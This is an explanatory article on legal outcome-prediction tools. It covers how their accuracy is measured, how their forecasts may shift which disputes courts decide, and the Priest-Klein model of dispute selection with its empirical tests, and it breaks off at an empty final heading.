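# How AI outcome predictions change which cases are decided, and what that does to measured accuracy

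## Outcome predictors and how their accuracy is measured

An outcome predictor is a statistical or AI model that estimates the probability of each possible outcome of a legal dispute. Lawyers have always made such forecasts from experience, while the software bases them on records of past cases. Several companies now sell these predictors to law firms, insurers and investors, often with a stated accuracy figure. That figure is measured on cases that a court decided. Most disputes end before a court rules, and a forecast may affect which ones reach a ruling, so a predictor's measured accuracy can change even when the predictor stays the same.

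### How a dispute ends

A dispute here means a disagreement that someone could take to court, whether or not anyone does. Many disputes end before anyone sues, because the injured person gives up or the other side pays. After the plaintiff (the party who sues) files a suit, it can still end without a trial. The plaintiff can drop it, and under the US federal rules needs no permission to do so until the defendant has responded, as the National Agricultural Law Center's *Procedures* explains. The parties can settle. A judge can dismiss the suit at the defendant's request, enter a default judgment against a defendant who never answers, or grant summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The remaining cases go to trial before a judge or jury.

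Only some of these endings reveal who would have won, including verdicts and summary judgments. A settlement does not, because a plaintiff who accepts $40,000 might have won five times as much in court, or nothing. A plaintiff who drops a suit may have had a weak claim or may have run out of money. A default judgment names a winner, but one side took no part in the case. Court records also make some endings hard to tell apart. *Assessing the Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts*, from the National Center for State Courts, counts a dismissal "with prejudice", which bars the plaintiff from suing again, as a settlement because settling parties commonly close their cases that way. A researcher who read every dismissal as a win for the defendant would misclassify many of those cases.

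A decided case is a dispute that ends in a ruling for one side, by trial, motion or default. A tried case is one decided by trial.

Only 0.4% of the civil cases that federal district courts closed in the year to September 30, 2025 reached trial (1,681 of 407,379), according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. Personal injury suits between citizens of different states accounted for 162,125 of the closed cases and only 115 of the trials, but the share is still just 0.6% without them. In 1990 the overall share was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*.

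England and Wales have more trials and far more defaults. The county courts received 1.94 million claims in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Defendants contested 279,000 claims, and 54,000 went to trial. The courts entered 1.2 million judgments, 93% of them by default. The pattern held in April to June 2026. Claimants lodged a record 571,250 claims in that quarter, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026), and Law Gazette reported that there were 12,000 trials and that 94% of judgments were by default.

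### What a predictor takes in, and who uses it

Pre/Dicta, a New York product launched in 2022, predicts how a judge will rule on a motion. The user enters only a docket number, and the software looks up the court, judge, parties and law firms, then adds biographical data on the judge, such as education, net worth and political affiliation. It does not use the complaint, and its chief executive, Dan Rabinowitz, said in Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023), "We don't look at the law or the facts." In a demonstration described in LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022), the software gave a 93% chance that the judge would grant a motion and estimated 299 days until the ruling.

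Other predictors work from text. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments, and used it to forecast each justice's vote. Predict.Law, a product for law firms, instead estimates how much a case is worth.

Buyers use these forecasts to decide what to do with a dispute. According to Pre/Dicta's executives, quoted in LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025), insurers use the product to assess claims early, law firms use it to position themselves in settlement talks, and some mediators use it to give both sides a more realistic view of their chances. Quinn Emanuel, a large litigation firm, was to build the product into its work firmwide in 2024, according to Above the Law's *3 Questions For A Legal Tech Founder And Handicapper (Part I)*. Litigation funders,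 who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds, are another natural market. Axios put their US commitments for 2022 at $3.2 billion or more. By January 2026, firms were also using forecasts in their own bookkeeping. The presenter in Stanford Law School's *Predict.Law* (2026) showed a dashboard that adds up the predicted value of a firm's open cases, $11.6 million in the example, and said a managing partner had asked for it to track revenue.

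Nearly all of this evidence comes from vendors and their customers. It shows what the products are for and that some firms pay for them, but not how often a forecast changed anyone's decision.

Even less is known about how people without lawyers use outcome predictors. In the last quarter of 2025, both sides had a lawyer in only 39% of the defended claims in the Ministry of Justice's figures. People without a lawyer can ask a chatbot whether a claim is worth fighting, which makes the chatbot an outcome predictor. The closest evidence is a June 2025 National Center for State Courts report on generative AI and court filings, quoted by the Center for Justice & Democracy. It found that filings were rising in contract cases but not in tort or real estate. This finding doesn't show whether people used AI to predict outcomes, and contract filings can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

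### Four measures, ten invented cases

Suppose a court has decided ten cases. A predictor gave the plaintiff an 80% chance in five of them, and the plaintiff won four. It gave the plaintiff a 40% chance in the other five, and the plaintiff won two.

The base rate is the share of cases in a group that end in a given way. Plaintiffs won six of the ten cases, so the base rate of plaintiff wins is 60%.

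Accuracy is the share of cases in which the outcome rated most likely is the one that occurs. Suppose a predictor favors the plaintiff in the first five of ten cases and is right four times, then favors the defendant in the other five and is right three times. Its accuracy is 70%. Always predicting a win for the plaintiff would have been right in 60% of these cases, so the predictor improves on that rule by only ten percentage points. Even a high accuracy figure can show no improvement over such a rule. At least 93% of the judgments that county courts in England and Wales entered in 2025 were defaults, so always predicting a win for the claimant would have been right for at least that share.

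Predictions are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Calibration is perfect here because plaintiffs won 80% of the cases in which their predicted chance of winning was 80%, and 40% of those in which it was 40%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a predictor ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen won case has a higher score than a randomly chosen lost one, with ties counting as half. For example, six won cases and four lost ones make 24 pairs of one won and one lost case. If the won case has the higher score in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the lost case has the higher score in 2, the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

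Different forecasts for the same ten cases pull the measures apart:

| Plaintiff's forecast chance | Accuracy | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in five cases, 40% in five | 70% | Yes | 0.71 |
| 60% in all ten | 60% | Yes | 0.50 |
| 99% in five cases, 1% in five | 70% | No | 0.71 |

The predictors in the top and bottom rows are equally accurate, but the bottom one would do far more damage in a negotiation. A plaintiff who believes she has a 99% chance of winning will turn down offers she should take if her real chance is 80%. Vendors advertise accuracy, but people deciding whether to settle need good probabilities, so calibration is the measure closest to their purpose.

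Measured accuracy also depends on whether individual votes or case outcomes are scored. In the Supreme Court term that began in October 2024, Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes. The leading aggregator of human forecasts was more accurate on votes, at 80%, but less accurate on case outcomes, at 76%. Stiglitz advises some caution about the case-level result because one term contains few cases.

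Some published accuracy scores mean very little because the test data revealed the outcome. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) describes a review by Medvedeva and colleagues of papers that claimed to predict court judgments. The vast majority did not try to predict judgments, and many instead gave the model text from the judgment itself, including the verdict. Accuracy was much lower in the few studies that did forecast outcomes.

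### Which cases the 86% describes

Pre/Dicta's advertised accuracy is a useful example because the company has repeated it for years with little change. At the launch in June 2022, Pre/Dicta's *How Will a Federal Judge Rule on Your Motion to Dismiss?* claimed "verified 86% accuracy" without saying who had verified it. LawNext reported 86.7% the following week. By November 2023, Pre/Dicta (2023) was claiming 85% across all 94 federal districts, and LawNext repeated 85% in August 2025.

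The claim covers only rulings on motions to dismiss. A motion to dismiss is a defendant's request, usually made early, that the judge end the suit because of a legal defect in it. The test therefore excludes disputes that never reached federal court, suits in which the defendant answered the complaint without filing such a motion, and suits that settled or otherwise ended before the judge ruled. If the judge denies the motion, the suit moves on to discovery (the exchange of evidence) and can still end in most of the ways it could before, so a correct prediction of a denial doesn't show who will win.

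Axios reported that judges dismiss suits against corporations 58% or 59% of the time, depending on the party of the president who appointed them. Always guessing "dismissed" would therefore be wrong about 41 times in a hundred, while Pre/Dicta, with its claimed 86% accuracy, would be wrong about 14 times. The comparison is rough because the base rate covers only corporate defendants, but if the claim holds, the gain is large. Experienced lawyers are harder to beat than a fixed guess, though. Herbert Dixon, a retired judge, told Axios that most observers who know their court well could probably predict outcomes "well over 50%" of the time.

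The company did not report in either announcement how many rulings it tested, how it counted motions granted in part, or how the stated probabilities compared with results. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell whether the drop from 86% to 85% reflects rounding, wider coverage or a change in the cases.

Rabinowitz said accuracy was about three points lower for judges new to the bench in 2022, and he put it at 81% for them in 2023. The headline number is an average over easier and harder cases, so it would fall if new judges decided a larger share of the motions, even if the software stayed the same.

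Customers also use the product for cases well outside the tested group. They can enter the details of an unfiled suit and compare courts before choosing one, and insurers consult it when a claim first arrives. For these users, the target population (the set of cases an accuracy figure is meant to describe) includes disputes that will never produce a ruling on any motion.

### From forecasts to misleading scores

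Nobody sells these products as passive observers of litigation. Pre/Dicta's launch statement named settlement, investment of capital and choice of forum as decisions that its forecasts should inform, and a vendor listing, Legaltech Hub's *PreDicta*, offers help in picking the best moments to "push, settle, or time negotiations". Axios expected that wide use could reduce the number of cases taken to court. If any of this is right, deployment (giving the forecasts to people who act on them) feeds back into the accuracy figure, in four steps:

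1. Forecasts change what the parties believe about their chances.
2. Those beliefs change which disputes they settle, drop or pursue.
3. Courts therefore decide a different set of cases.
4. Accuracy measured on the decided cases then misstates the predictor's accuracy on the others.

The legal scholar Christopher Markou of the University of Nottingham raises a broader version of the worry in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026). He observes that evaluators typically assess prediction systems for accuracy and bias, and argues that prediction alters adjudication itself. He is concerned with the authority of law, while the four steps amount to a narrower, statistical claim that data could refute.

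Suppose the parties in the ten invented cases had seen the forecasts, and the five cases rated at 80% had settled. The court would then have decided only the five rated at 40%. The predictor was right in three of these, so its measured accuracy would be 60% instead of 70%, and its AUC would drop to 0.5 because every remaining case has the same score. It would still be calibrated, since plaintiffs won two of the five, or 40%. If the cases rated at 40% had settled instead, accuracy would have risen to 80%.

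The argument can fail at any step. Parties may ignore the forecast, or their lawyers may already have told them the same thing. Forecasts might also lead to more settlements among easy and hard cases alike, so that courts would decide fewer cases but accuracy would stay about the same. The effect on accuracy depends largely on which disputes the parties settle. The best-known theory, the Priest-Klein model of 1984, implies that they tend to settle lopsided disputes and leave close ones to the courts.

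Even a small effect on how often parties settle could greatly reduce the number of tried cases. If the parties to 800 of the 1,681 federal civil cases that reached trial in the year to September 2025 had settled instead, the number of tried cases would have fallen by almost half, but the share of all federal civil cases reaching trial would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points.

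## The Priest-Klein model of which disputes go to trial

Two sides who expect the same result in court have little reason to pay for a trial. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used that idea to model which disputes go to trial instead of settling and how often plaintiffs win at trial. By one standard count, the article ranks 47th in citations among all legal articles (Klerman and Lee, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, 2025). Lawyers remember it mainly for the prediction that plaintiffs will win about half of tried cases, which holds only under conditions that real litigation does not seem to meet.

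### Facts, estimates and probabilities

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates the idea with a road accident. The driver is liable if she was exceeding the 30 mph speed limit. Each side's estimate of her speed is usually accurate to within 5 mph. If she was doing 50, she may believe it was 45 and the injured plaintiff may believe it was 55, but both expect her to lose, so they settle. If she was doing 30, she may believe it was 25 and he may believe it was 35. Each then expects to win, so settlement talks will probably fail.

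Priest and Klein give every dispute a number, y, for how far the facts favor the plaintiff. The plaintiff wins if y exceeds the decision standard, y₀. In the example, y is the driver's true speed and y₀ is 30. A court that knew the facts would always reach the same result, so the plaintiff's true chance of winning is either 0 or 1. All the uncertainty comes from the parties' imperfect knowledge of where their case lies on this scale.

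The plaintiff's estimate of y is yp = y + εp, and the defendant's is yd = y + εd. The errors εp and εd are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero. Their standard deviation, σ (sigma), is the prediction error and is the same for both sides. Both sides know the decision standard and know that their own estimate may be off.

Each side then turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win:

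Pp = Φ((yp − y₀)/σ) and Pd = Φ((yd − y₀)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Pd is the defendant's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning. A plaintiff whose estimate equals the standard puts his chance of winning at 50%, and one whose estimate is one σ above it puts his at 84%.

Earlier economists (William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould) took the two parties' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning as given. Klerman and Lee suggest that Priest and Klein had a good technical reason to start from the facts instead. If a plaintiff's true chance is 98% and parties misjudge chances by five points in either direction, some will arrive at an impossible 103%. Priest and Klein avoid this problem by placing the facts on a line without ends.

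### The condition for trial

Let J be the sum that the defendant pays if the plaintiff wins. A trial costs the plaintiff Cp and the defendant Cd, while settling costs them Sp and Sd. If both care only about the average result, the plaintiff will accept no less than PpJ − Cp + Sp, and the defendant will pay no more than PdJ + Cd − Sd. They go to trial when the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum. With C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs, that condition becomes

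Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

A dispute goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of his chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than the costs that settlement would save, as a share of the stakes. Two sides who agree on the plaintiff's chance will settle, for a large sum if both put it at 90% and a small one if both put it at 10%.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and each side would spend $15,000 on a trial or $5,000 on a settlement. C is then $30,000, S is $10,000 and the threshold is 20 percentage points. In one of two disputes that Klerman and Lee work through, the plaintiff's estimate lies on the decision standard and the defendant's lies one σ below it. The plaintiff therefore puts his chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points, which exceeds the threshold. With the hypothetical costs above, the plaintiff wants at least $40,000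 to settle and the defendant will pay at most $26,000, so they go to trial.

In the other dispute, the two estimates are again one σ apart, but the plaintiff's is two σ below the standard and the defendant's is three σ below. The plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win at about 2%, and the defendant puts it at about 0.1%. The gap is only about 2 points, far below the threshold, so they settle. The same amount of disagreement about the facts now barely affects who they think will win.

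The gap changes smoothly between these cases. For estimates one σ apart, the gap peaks at 38 points when the estimates lie half a σ on either side of the standard. It falls to 14 points when the plaintiff's estimate is one σ below the standard and the defendant's is two σ below. Most trials therefore come from close disputes, although a lopsided dispute can still go to trial if the two sides' errors are large enough and in opposite directions.

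### Why the win rate approaches 50%

The model's famous prediction is about what happens as σ shrinks, meaning that both sides get better at judging their case. Priest and Klein argued for it with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman (2016) gave a full proof 32 years later in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, and the main steps are short.

A dispute's distance from the standard, in units of the prediction error, is z = (y − y₀)/σ. The plaintiff's and defendant's estimates, rescaled the same way, are u and v. Each equals z plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If K = (C − S)/J, the dispute goes to trial when Φ(u) − Φ(v) > K. This condition no longer contains σ or y₀, so the chance of trial, T(z), depends only on z. A driver 4 mph over the limit when σ is 2 is as likely to go to trial as one 10 mph over when σ is 5.

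T is also symmetric when the stakes are equal. Because the bell curve is symmetric, Φ(u) − Φ(v) equals Φ(−v) − Φ(−u). For every dispute at z with estimates u and v, there is an equally likely mirror image at −z, in which the plaintiff's estimate is −v and the defendant's is −u. The gap in probabilities is the same in both, so T(z) = T(−z). A dispute that the plaintiff would win is therefore as likely to reach trial as one that the defendant would win, if both are equally far from the standard.

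This doesn't yet give 50%, because there may be more disputes on one side than on the other. Let g(y) be the density of disputes at each point on the line. The plaintiff's win rate at trial is

W = (∫ T(z) g(y₀ + σz) dz, for z above 0) ÷ (∫ T(z) g(y₀ + σz) dz, for all z)

As σ approaches zero, y₀ + σz approaches y₀ for every z, so g(y₀ + σz) approaches the constant g(y₀). This constant cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving the area under T to the right of zero divided by the whole area, which is one half by symmetry. The cancellation requires the area under T to be finite. Lee and Klerman show that it is, because T falls at least as fast as 1/z² far from the standard.

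An invented example shows how slowly this can work. Suppose 1,000 accidents lead to disputes, with true speeds between 20 and 40 mph. The number of disputes per mph falls in a straight line from 100 at 20 mph to zero at 40 mph. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example replaces the smooth curve T with a band around the limit whose width is proportional to σ. Disputes inside the band go to trial, and the rest settle.

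| True speeds that go to trial | Share of disputes tried | Plaintiff's win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mph | 100% | 25% |
| 22 to 38 mph | 80% | 30% |
| 25 to 35 mph | 50% | 37.5% |
| 26.7 to 33.3 mph | 33% | 41.7% |
| 29 to 31 mph | 10% | 47.5% |
| 29.9 to 30.1 mph | 1% | 49.8% |

The win rate comes close to 50% only when almost every dispute settles. If σ were 0, both sides would know the result, so no dispute would go to trial and there would be no win rate to measure.

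### Five hypotheses

Klerman and Lee distinguish five claims that readers have taken from the 1984 article, and the proofs support some much better than others.

The model's most modest hypothesis, the trial selection hypothesis, is that tried disputes are "neither a random nor a representative sample of the set of all disputes." Lee and Klerman proved it in 2016 for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and everywhere above zero. Models in which one party holds private information also imply it, though they predict that different disputes go to trial.

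The fifty-percent limit hypothesis, derived above, also holds for every distribution of that kind if the stakes are equal, and the errors need not follow a bell curve. The continuity assumption may fail, however, when people adjust their behavior to a legal standard. Drivers who know the speed limit tend to stay just under it, and doctors or manufacturers may likewise take just enough care to meet the standard that applies to them. If this behavior made disputes four times as dense just below the standard as just above it, the limiting win rate would be 20%, because g would no longer be the same on both sides of y₀.

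Many people who cite the 50% prediction probably have the fifty-percent bias hypothesis in mind. Under this hypothesis, the plaintiff's win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would have been if every dispute had gone to trial, as in all but the first row of the table. This is not a claim about a limit. Lee and Klerman proved it for equal stakes and sufficiently small prediction errors, except when plaintiffs would have won exactly half of all disputes. For larger errors, they proved it only under a stricter assumption about the distribution, which a bell curve satisfies but many other shapes do not. The hypothesis fails, for example, if plaintiffs would win 450 of 1,000 disputes but only 20 of the 100 closest ones, and those 100 go to trial. The win rate at trial is then 20%, which is further from 50% than the original 45%.

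Under the asymmetric stakes hypothesis, the side with more to gain or lose wins more than half of the trials. A manufacturer that loses a product liability suit may also lose customers and face further suits. A patent holder can no longer sue other infringers if a court finds the patent invalid. If the plaintiff stands to gain αJ and the defendant stands to lose J, the condition for trial becomes αPp − Pd > K. When α is 0.5 and K is 0.2, even a plaintiff who is certain of winning will settle unless the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance below 30%. With equal stakes, that threshold would be 80%. A defendant with more at stake therefore settles unless it is confident of winning, so it usually wins the cases that go to trial.

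Lee and Klerman also proved this result in the limit of small errors. If α is greater than 1 + K, the plaintiff has so much more to gain than the defendant has to lose that the case goes to trial even when both sides know the plaintiff will win. The plaintiff's win rate then approaches 100%. Klerman and Lee think stakes are unequal in a large fraction of real cases, which alone would make 50% a poor default.

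Of Priest and Klein's hypotheses, the no inferences hypothesis is the one that fails. It holds that researchers can learn nothing about the law or about judges from how often plaintiffs win. Priest and Klein reasoned that if tried disputes always cluster around the decision standard, a change in the law moves the cluster but doesn't change the win rate. Klerman and Lee (2014) replied in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that selection is only partial, so researchers can still learn something from the win rate.

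The invented accidents support this reply but also show its limits. If the speed limit drops from 30 to 25 mph, the share of all disputes that plaintiffs would win rises from 25% to 56%. The plaintiff win rate at trial rises only from 37.5% to 41.7% if trials cover disputes within 5 mph of the limit, and from 47.5% to 48.3% if they cover only those within 1 mph. The trial win rate moves in the right direction in both cases, but a researcher who used the size of that change to measure the new law's effect would badly underestimate it.

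Lee and Klerman note that a change in the law that favors plaintiffs may even lower their win rate at trial when parties know how disputes are distributed and judge their own case very accurately. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, objects more broadly that the conditions under which the 2014 argument works are hard to check, and that assuming them is little different from assuming that selection isn't a problem. The two positions are fairly close, because although the no inferences hypothesis is false as a general rule, anyone who wants to infer a change in the law from trial results still has to defend some assumption about the disputes that settled.

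### Bargaining and shared information

Priest and Klein assume that the parties settle whenever some sum would suit both of them, and go to trial when none would. The second part is beyond dispute, but the first is much less obvious, because real negotiators sometimes fail to reach a deal that both would have preferred to a trial. For example, a plaintiff who would take $40,000 may hold out for $60,000 and misjudge how much the defendant will pay.

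Klerman and colleagues therefore rebuilt the model with explicit rules for bargaining. When one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, fairly close disputes still tend to go to trial, but the side making the offer wins more than 50% of the trials. A plaintiff who makes the offer settles nearly all the disputes he would probably lose, along with those he is almost sure to win. He takes to trial a middle group that he is likely but not certain to win.

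In another version of the model, each side submits a sealed bid to a third party. If the plaintiff's demand is no higher than the defendant's offer, the dispute settles for the average of the two. Otherwise it goes to trial. When both sides have the same costs and bargain equally hard, close disputes go to trial, and plaintiffs win half of them for some values of the costs and other parameters. When one side bargains harder, the win rate can be far from 50%. So the claim about close disputes holds under most of these changes, but the 50% figure depends on details of negotiation that outsiders rarely see.

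Another objection is that the parties in the model never learn from each other. If two people with the same background beliefs honestly shared their estimates, they would end up agreeing, and every dispute would settle. Lee and Klerman answer that litigants have good reasons not to be honest. A plaintiff who privately doubts his case gains nothing by admitting it. Their answer explains why some disagreement remains after negotiation. But an offer still reveals something about the person who makes it, and the 1984 model leaves that out.

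Independent errors are also unrealistic, since both sides usually read the same documents and hear from the same witnesses. The 2016 proof that the limit is 50% does not require independence, but positively correlated errors lead to fewer trials. Disagreement depends on the difference between the two errors, and if their correlation were 0.75, the typical distance between the estimates would be half what it is with independent errors. Two sides can then be badly wrong about their case and still settle, because they are wrong in the same direction.

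Priest and Klein also assume that every plaintiff can threaten a trial, however weak the case. In the dispute with a 2% chance of winning, the plaintiff could expect about $2,000 from a trial that would cost him $15,000, yet in the model the defendant pays to avoid it. A real defendant might refuse and wait for the plaintiff to give up. Klerman and colleagues allowed for this and still found that close disputes were the most likely to be tried, although plaintiffs would drop or never file many of the weakest claims.

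Priest and Klein's formula for turning the parties' estimates into probabilities ignores how common different kinds of dispute are. In the example of 1,000 invented accidents, with a speed limit of 30 mph and a prediction error of 2.5 mph, a plaintiff whose evidence points to exactly 30 mph would put his chance at 50% under the formula. The right figure is about 40%, because true speeds just below 30 are more common than speeds just above it. Gelbach regards the omission as a mathematical error. Lee and Klerman treat it as an assumption that the parties don't know the distribution of disputes, and they show that the win rate approaches the same value either way as prediction error approaches zero. With larger errors, the two versions can give different win rates. Records of past cases could show how common each kind of dispute is, but only among those that courts decided.

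Gelbach shows that accurate beliefs do not by themselves push the plaintiffs' win rate toward 50%. Suppose both sides know the outcome in 98% of disputes. In another 1%, each side is certain that it will lose, so they settle. In the last 1%, each side is certain that it will win, and only these disputes go to trial. If defendants turn out to be right in nine out of ten of them, plaintiffs win 10% of trials. Shrinking both groups from 1% to 0.1% makes the parties more accurate but leaves the win rate at 10%. This is consistent with the 2016 proof, whose 50% prediction depends on errors that affect both sides of the standard evenly.

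### How many cases settle

The limit would be a useful guide if nearly every dispute settled, and Priest and Klein believed nearly every one did. They had evidence that only about 1% of US cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. In the invented example, a 1% trial rate gives a win rate of 49.8%, which is close enough to 50% to ignore the difference.

Many cases end in neither a trial nor a settlement, for example by dismissal or default, so subtracting the trial rate from 100% overstates the settlement rate. The model assumes that every dispute either settles or goes to trial. With today's federal trial rate of 0.4%, the same subtraction would give a settlement rate of 99.6%.

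Klerman and Lee put the real US settlement rate at around two-thirds. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, give a somewhat lower figure for federal courts, about 57%. They used machine learning models trained on 11 million docket entries to identify cases that the parties had resolved themselves. They included cases in which the parties dropped only some claims or defendants and continued with the rest, so the share that ended entirely by agreement may be smaller. The paper also traces the popular claim that 95% of cases settle to studies that had subtracted trials from filings, as Priest and Klein did.

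The settlement rate varies widely by type of case. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) found that 84% of cases in its data from 2004 to 2013 settled, and that judges disposed of very few on motions. In these cases the plaintiff's lawyer earned a share of any money recovered, which gives lawyers a reason to turn away weak claims. Klerman and Lee report that the rate outside the United States is often 20% or lower.

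In the invented example, plaintiffs would win 25% of trials if every dispute were tried. They win 41.7% if a third of disputes fail to settle, and 30% if 80% fail to settle. Selection still raises the win rate in both cases, but the rate now also reflects the underlying mix of disputes. Klerman and Lee conclude that the limit results are probably irrelevant to real courts.

Priest and Klein also misjudged the threshold for trial. They set (C − S)/J at one third because US lawyers who work for a share of the winnings usually take about a third. But under a simple contingency fee, the plaintiff pays the same share whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the fee adds nothing to C − S, and including it makes the threshold too high. The figure also omits the defendant's costs, which makes the threshold too low. Klerman and Lee say that such errors led Priest and Klein to underestimate how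 badly parties predict outcomes, but the correct threshold is hard to determine without data on both sides' costs.

The threshold probably also differs between kinds of ruling. A motion to dismiss usually costs much less than a trial, so parties save less by settling just before the judge rules on one, and a smaller disagreement is enough to prevent a settlement. If that is right, rulings on motions should include a larger share of lopsided disputes than trials do. A predictor tested on motions, like Pre/Dicta's, would then have an easier mix of cases than one tested on trials, even if both drew on the same set of disputes.

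## Empirical tests of the Priest-Klein hypotheses

Testing whether tried disputes differ from settled ones requires knowing how the settled ones would have ended in court, which court records almost never show. A few studies have used other sources, including insurers' files and the verdicts of medieval juries. Most show that tried disputes are not a random sample, but the evidence for a 50% win rate is much weaker.

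### Why the hypotheses are hard to test

To test the fifty-percent bias hypothesis, a researcher would need to know how often plaintiffs would have won if every dispute had gone to trial. The fifty-percent limit hypothesis concerns a limit that real courts never reach. Both hypotheses also require equal stakes, but researchers seldom know what a particular case is worth to each side, so they usually make an assumption about a whole category of cases. For example, they may assume that doctors have more to lose from a malpractice verdict than patients have to gain, because a verdict harms a doctor's reputation.

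Most studies ignore these problems and check only whether plaintiffs win half of trials. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all of them find a different rate. Unequal stakes or a low settlement rate could explain the difference, so this does not refute Priest and Klein. But if some unobserved quantity can always explain the difference, the win rate alone can't test the theory.

Gelbach (2016) makes this objection more generally. He describes a litigation model by how the two sides' beliefs vary across disputes, how often plaintiffs would win given those beliefs, and how likely a dispute with those beliefs is to go to trial. The Priest-Klein model and its main rivals all fit this description. Chang and Hubbard (2018) explain in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* that almost any result that seems to favor a rival can therefore be made to fit the Priest-Klein model with the right choice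 of unobserved quantities. They state their assumptions about those quantities in advance so that the data can contradict the model.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers control the costs and the information. In a 1990 experiment that Chang and Hubbard describe, Linda Stanley and Don Coursey had people bargain over simulated lawsuits. Participants settled more often when trials cost more and when they could estimate the result more precisely. Both findings fit the condition for trial, though people may bargain differently over a real claim.

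### Settled and tried disputes compared

Insurers keep files on malpractice claims whether or not the claims settle. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, had medical experts judge the merit of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Klerman and Lee call this perhaps the best test of the trial selection hypothesis.

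A difference of that size can greatly change the mix of cases at trial. If half of 1,000 claims involved an error, 50 of the 500 claims with an error and 115 of the 500 without one would go to trial. Only 30% of the tried claims would then involve an error.

The experts, however, judged the medical care, not how a jury would decide. Studdert and Mello found that payment was more likely to be inconsistent with a claim's merit when the reviewers considered error a close call. Their data therefore show that merit affects which claims go to trial, but do not show how many of the settled claims the patients would have won.

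In thirteenth-century England, juries gave verdicts even in settled cases. Victims of crime or their relatives prosecuted many offenses themselves and could settle with the accused. From 1239, judges usually sent the accused to trial anyway. They didn't need the prosecutor's help because the jurors were local men, who either looked into the dispute before the trial or relied on reputation and rumor. Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (2012) compares the verdicts in 240 prosecutions from 1239 to 1263.

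| What the prosecutor did | Cases | Guilty as charged | Guilty in part | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 60 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Pursued the case to trial | 123 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| Dropped the case | 57 | 21% | 5% | 74% |

The 2025 review by Klerman and Lee reverses the main result, giving 82% for the tried cases and 37% for the settled ones. Klerman's own tables clearly show the lower figure for tried cases. Elsewhere, the review cites his study as an example of a low win rate at trial, which makes sense only if 37% is the figure for tried cases.

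Guilty defendants tended to settle and prosecutors tended to drop cases against innocent ones, so the two kinds of selection partly cancelled out. Across all 240 cases, juries found 45% of defendants guilty as charged, only eight percentage points more than in the cases that prosecutors pursued to trial. Comparing only those two rates would greatly underestimate how strongly the parties had sorted their cases.

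The study's main weakness is that more than half of the settled cases from these years have no recorded verdict. If all the defendants in those cases had been innocent, the share of guilty-as-charged verdicts among settled cases would fall from 82% to 38%, and the difference from tried cases would almost disappear. Klerman considers this implausible because clerks carefully recorded innocent verdicts in dropped cases. He thinks it more likely that judges sometimes didn't ask for a verdict because the defendant already owed a fine for settling.

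Jurors may also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman replies that this inference would have been reasonable only if guilty defendants did settle more often, which is itself a selection effect, and that it would not explain why partial-guilt verdicts were so common in the cases pursued to trial. But jurors could still have exaggerated a real tendency, so the true difference may be smaller than 45 points.

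Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, suggest by contrast that selection effects may be small or nonexistent. They used data from New York, where courts have since 1957 required lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to report what they recovered and what they charged. They compared settlements with trial awards, after multiplying each award by the overall chance that a plaintiff would win, and found that both the averages and the distributions were nearly the same. Since every existing model of litigation predicted some selection, they developed a new one that predicts none.

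However, equal payments do not rule out selection by the strength of the case. Suppose the plaintiffs who settled had an 80% chance of winning $100,000, while those who went to trial had a 40% chance of winning $200,000. Both claims would be worth $80,000 before costs, but the plaintiffs who settled would have won twice as often at trial. The New York data are good evidence that the parties did not sort their disputes by value, but weaker evidence about who would have won, which is what most outcome predictors forecast.

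In other courts, the value of a dispute does seem to be related to whether it goes to trial. Klerman and Lee cite Leandra Lederman's study of US Tax Court cases, which found that cases with more at stake were more likely to go to trial.

The trial selection hypothesis therefore has good support, but the effect varies widely in strength. The clearest evidence comes from malpractice claims and medieval prosecutions, where defendants probably had more at stake than the people who brought the cases. The effect could be much smaller, or run in the other direction, in an ordinary contract dispute.

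### Win rates and the 50% prediction

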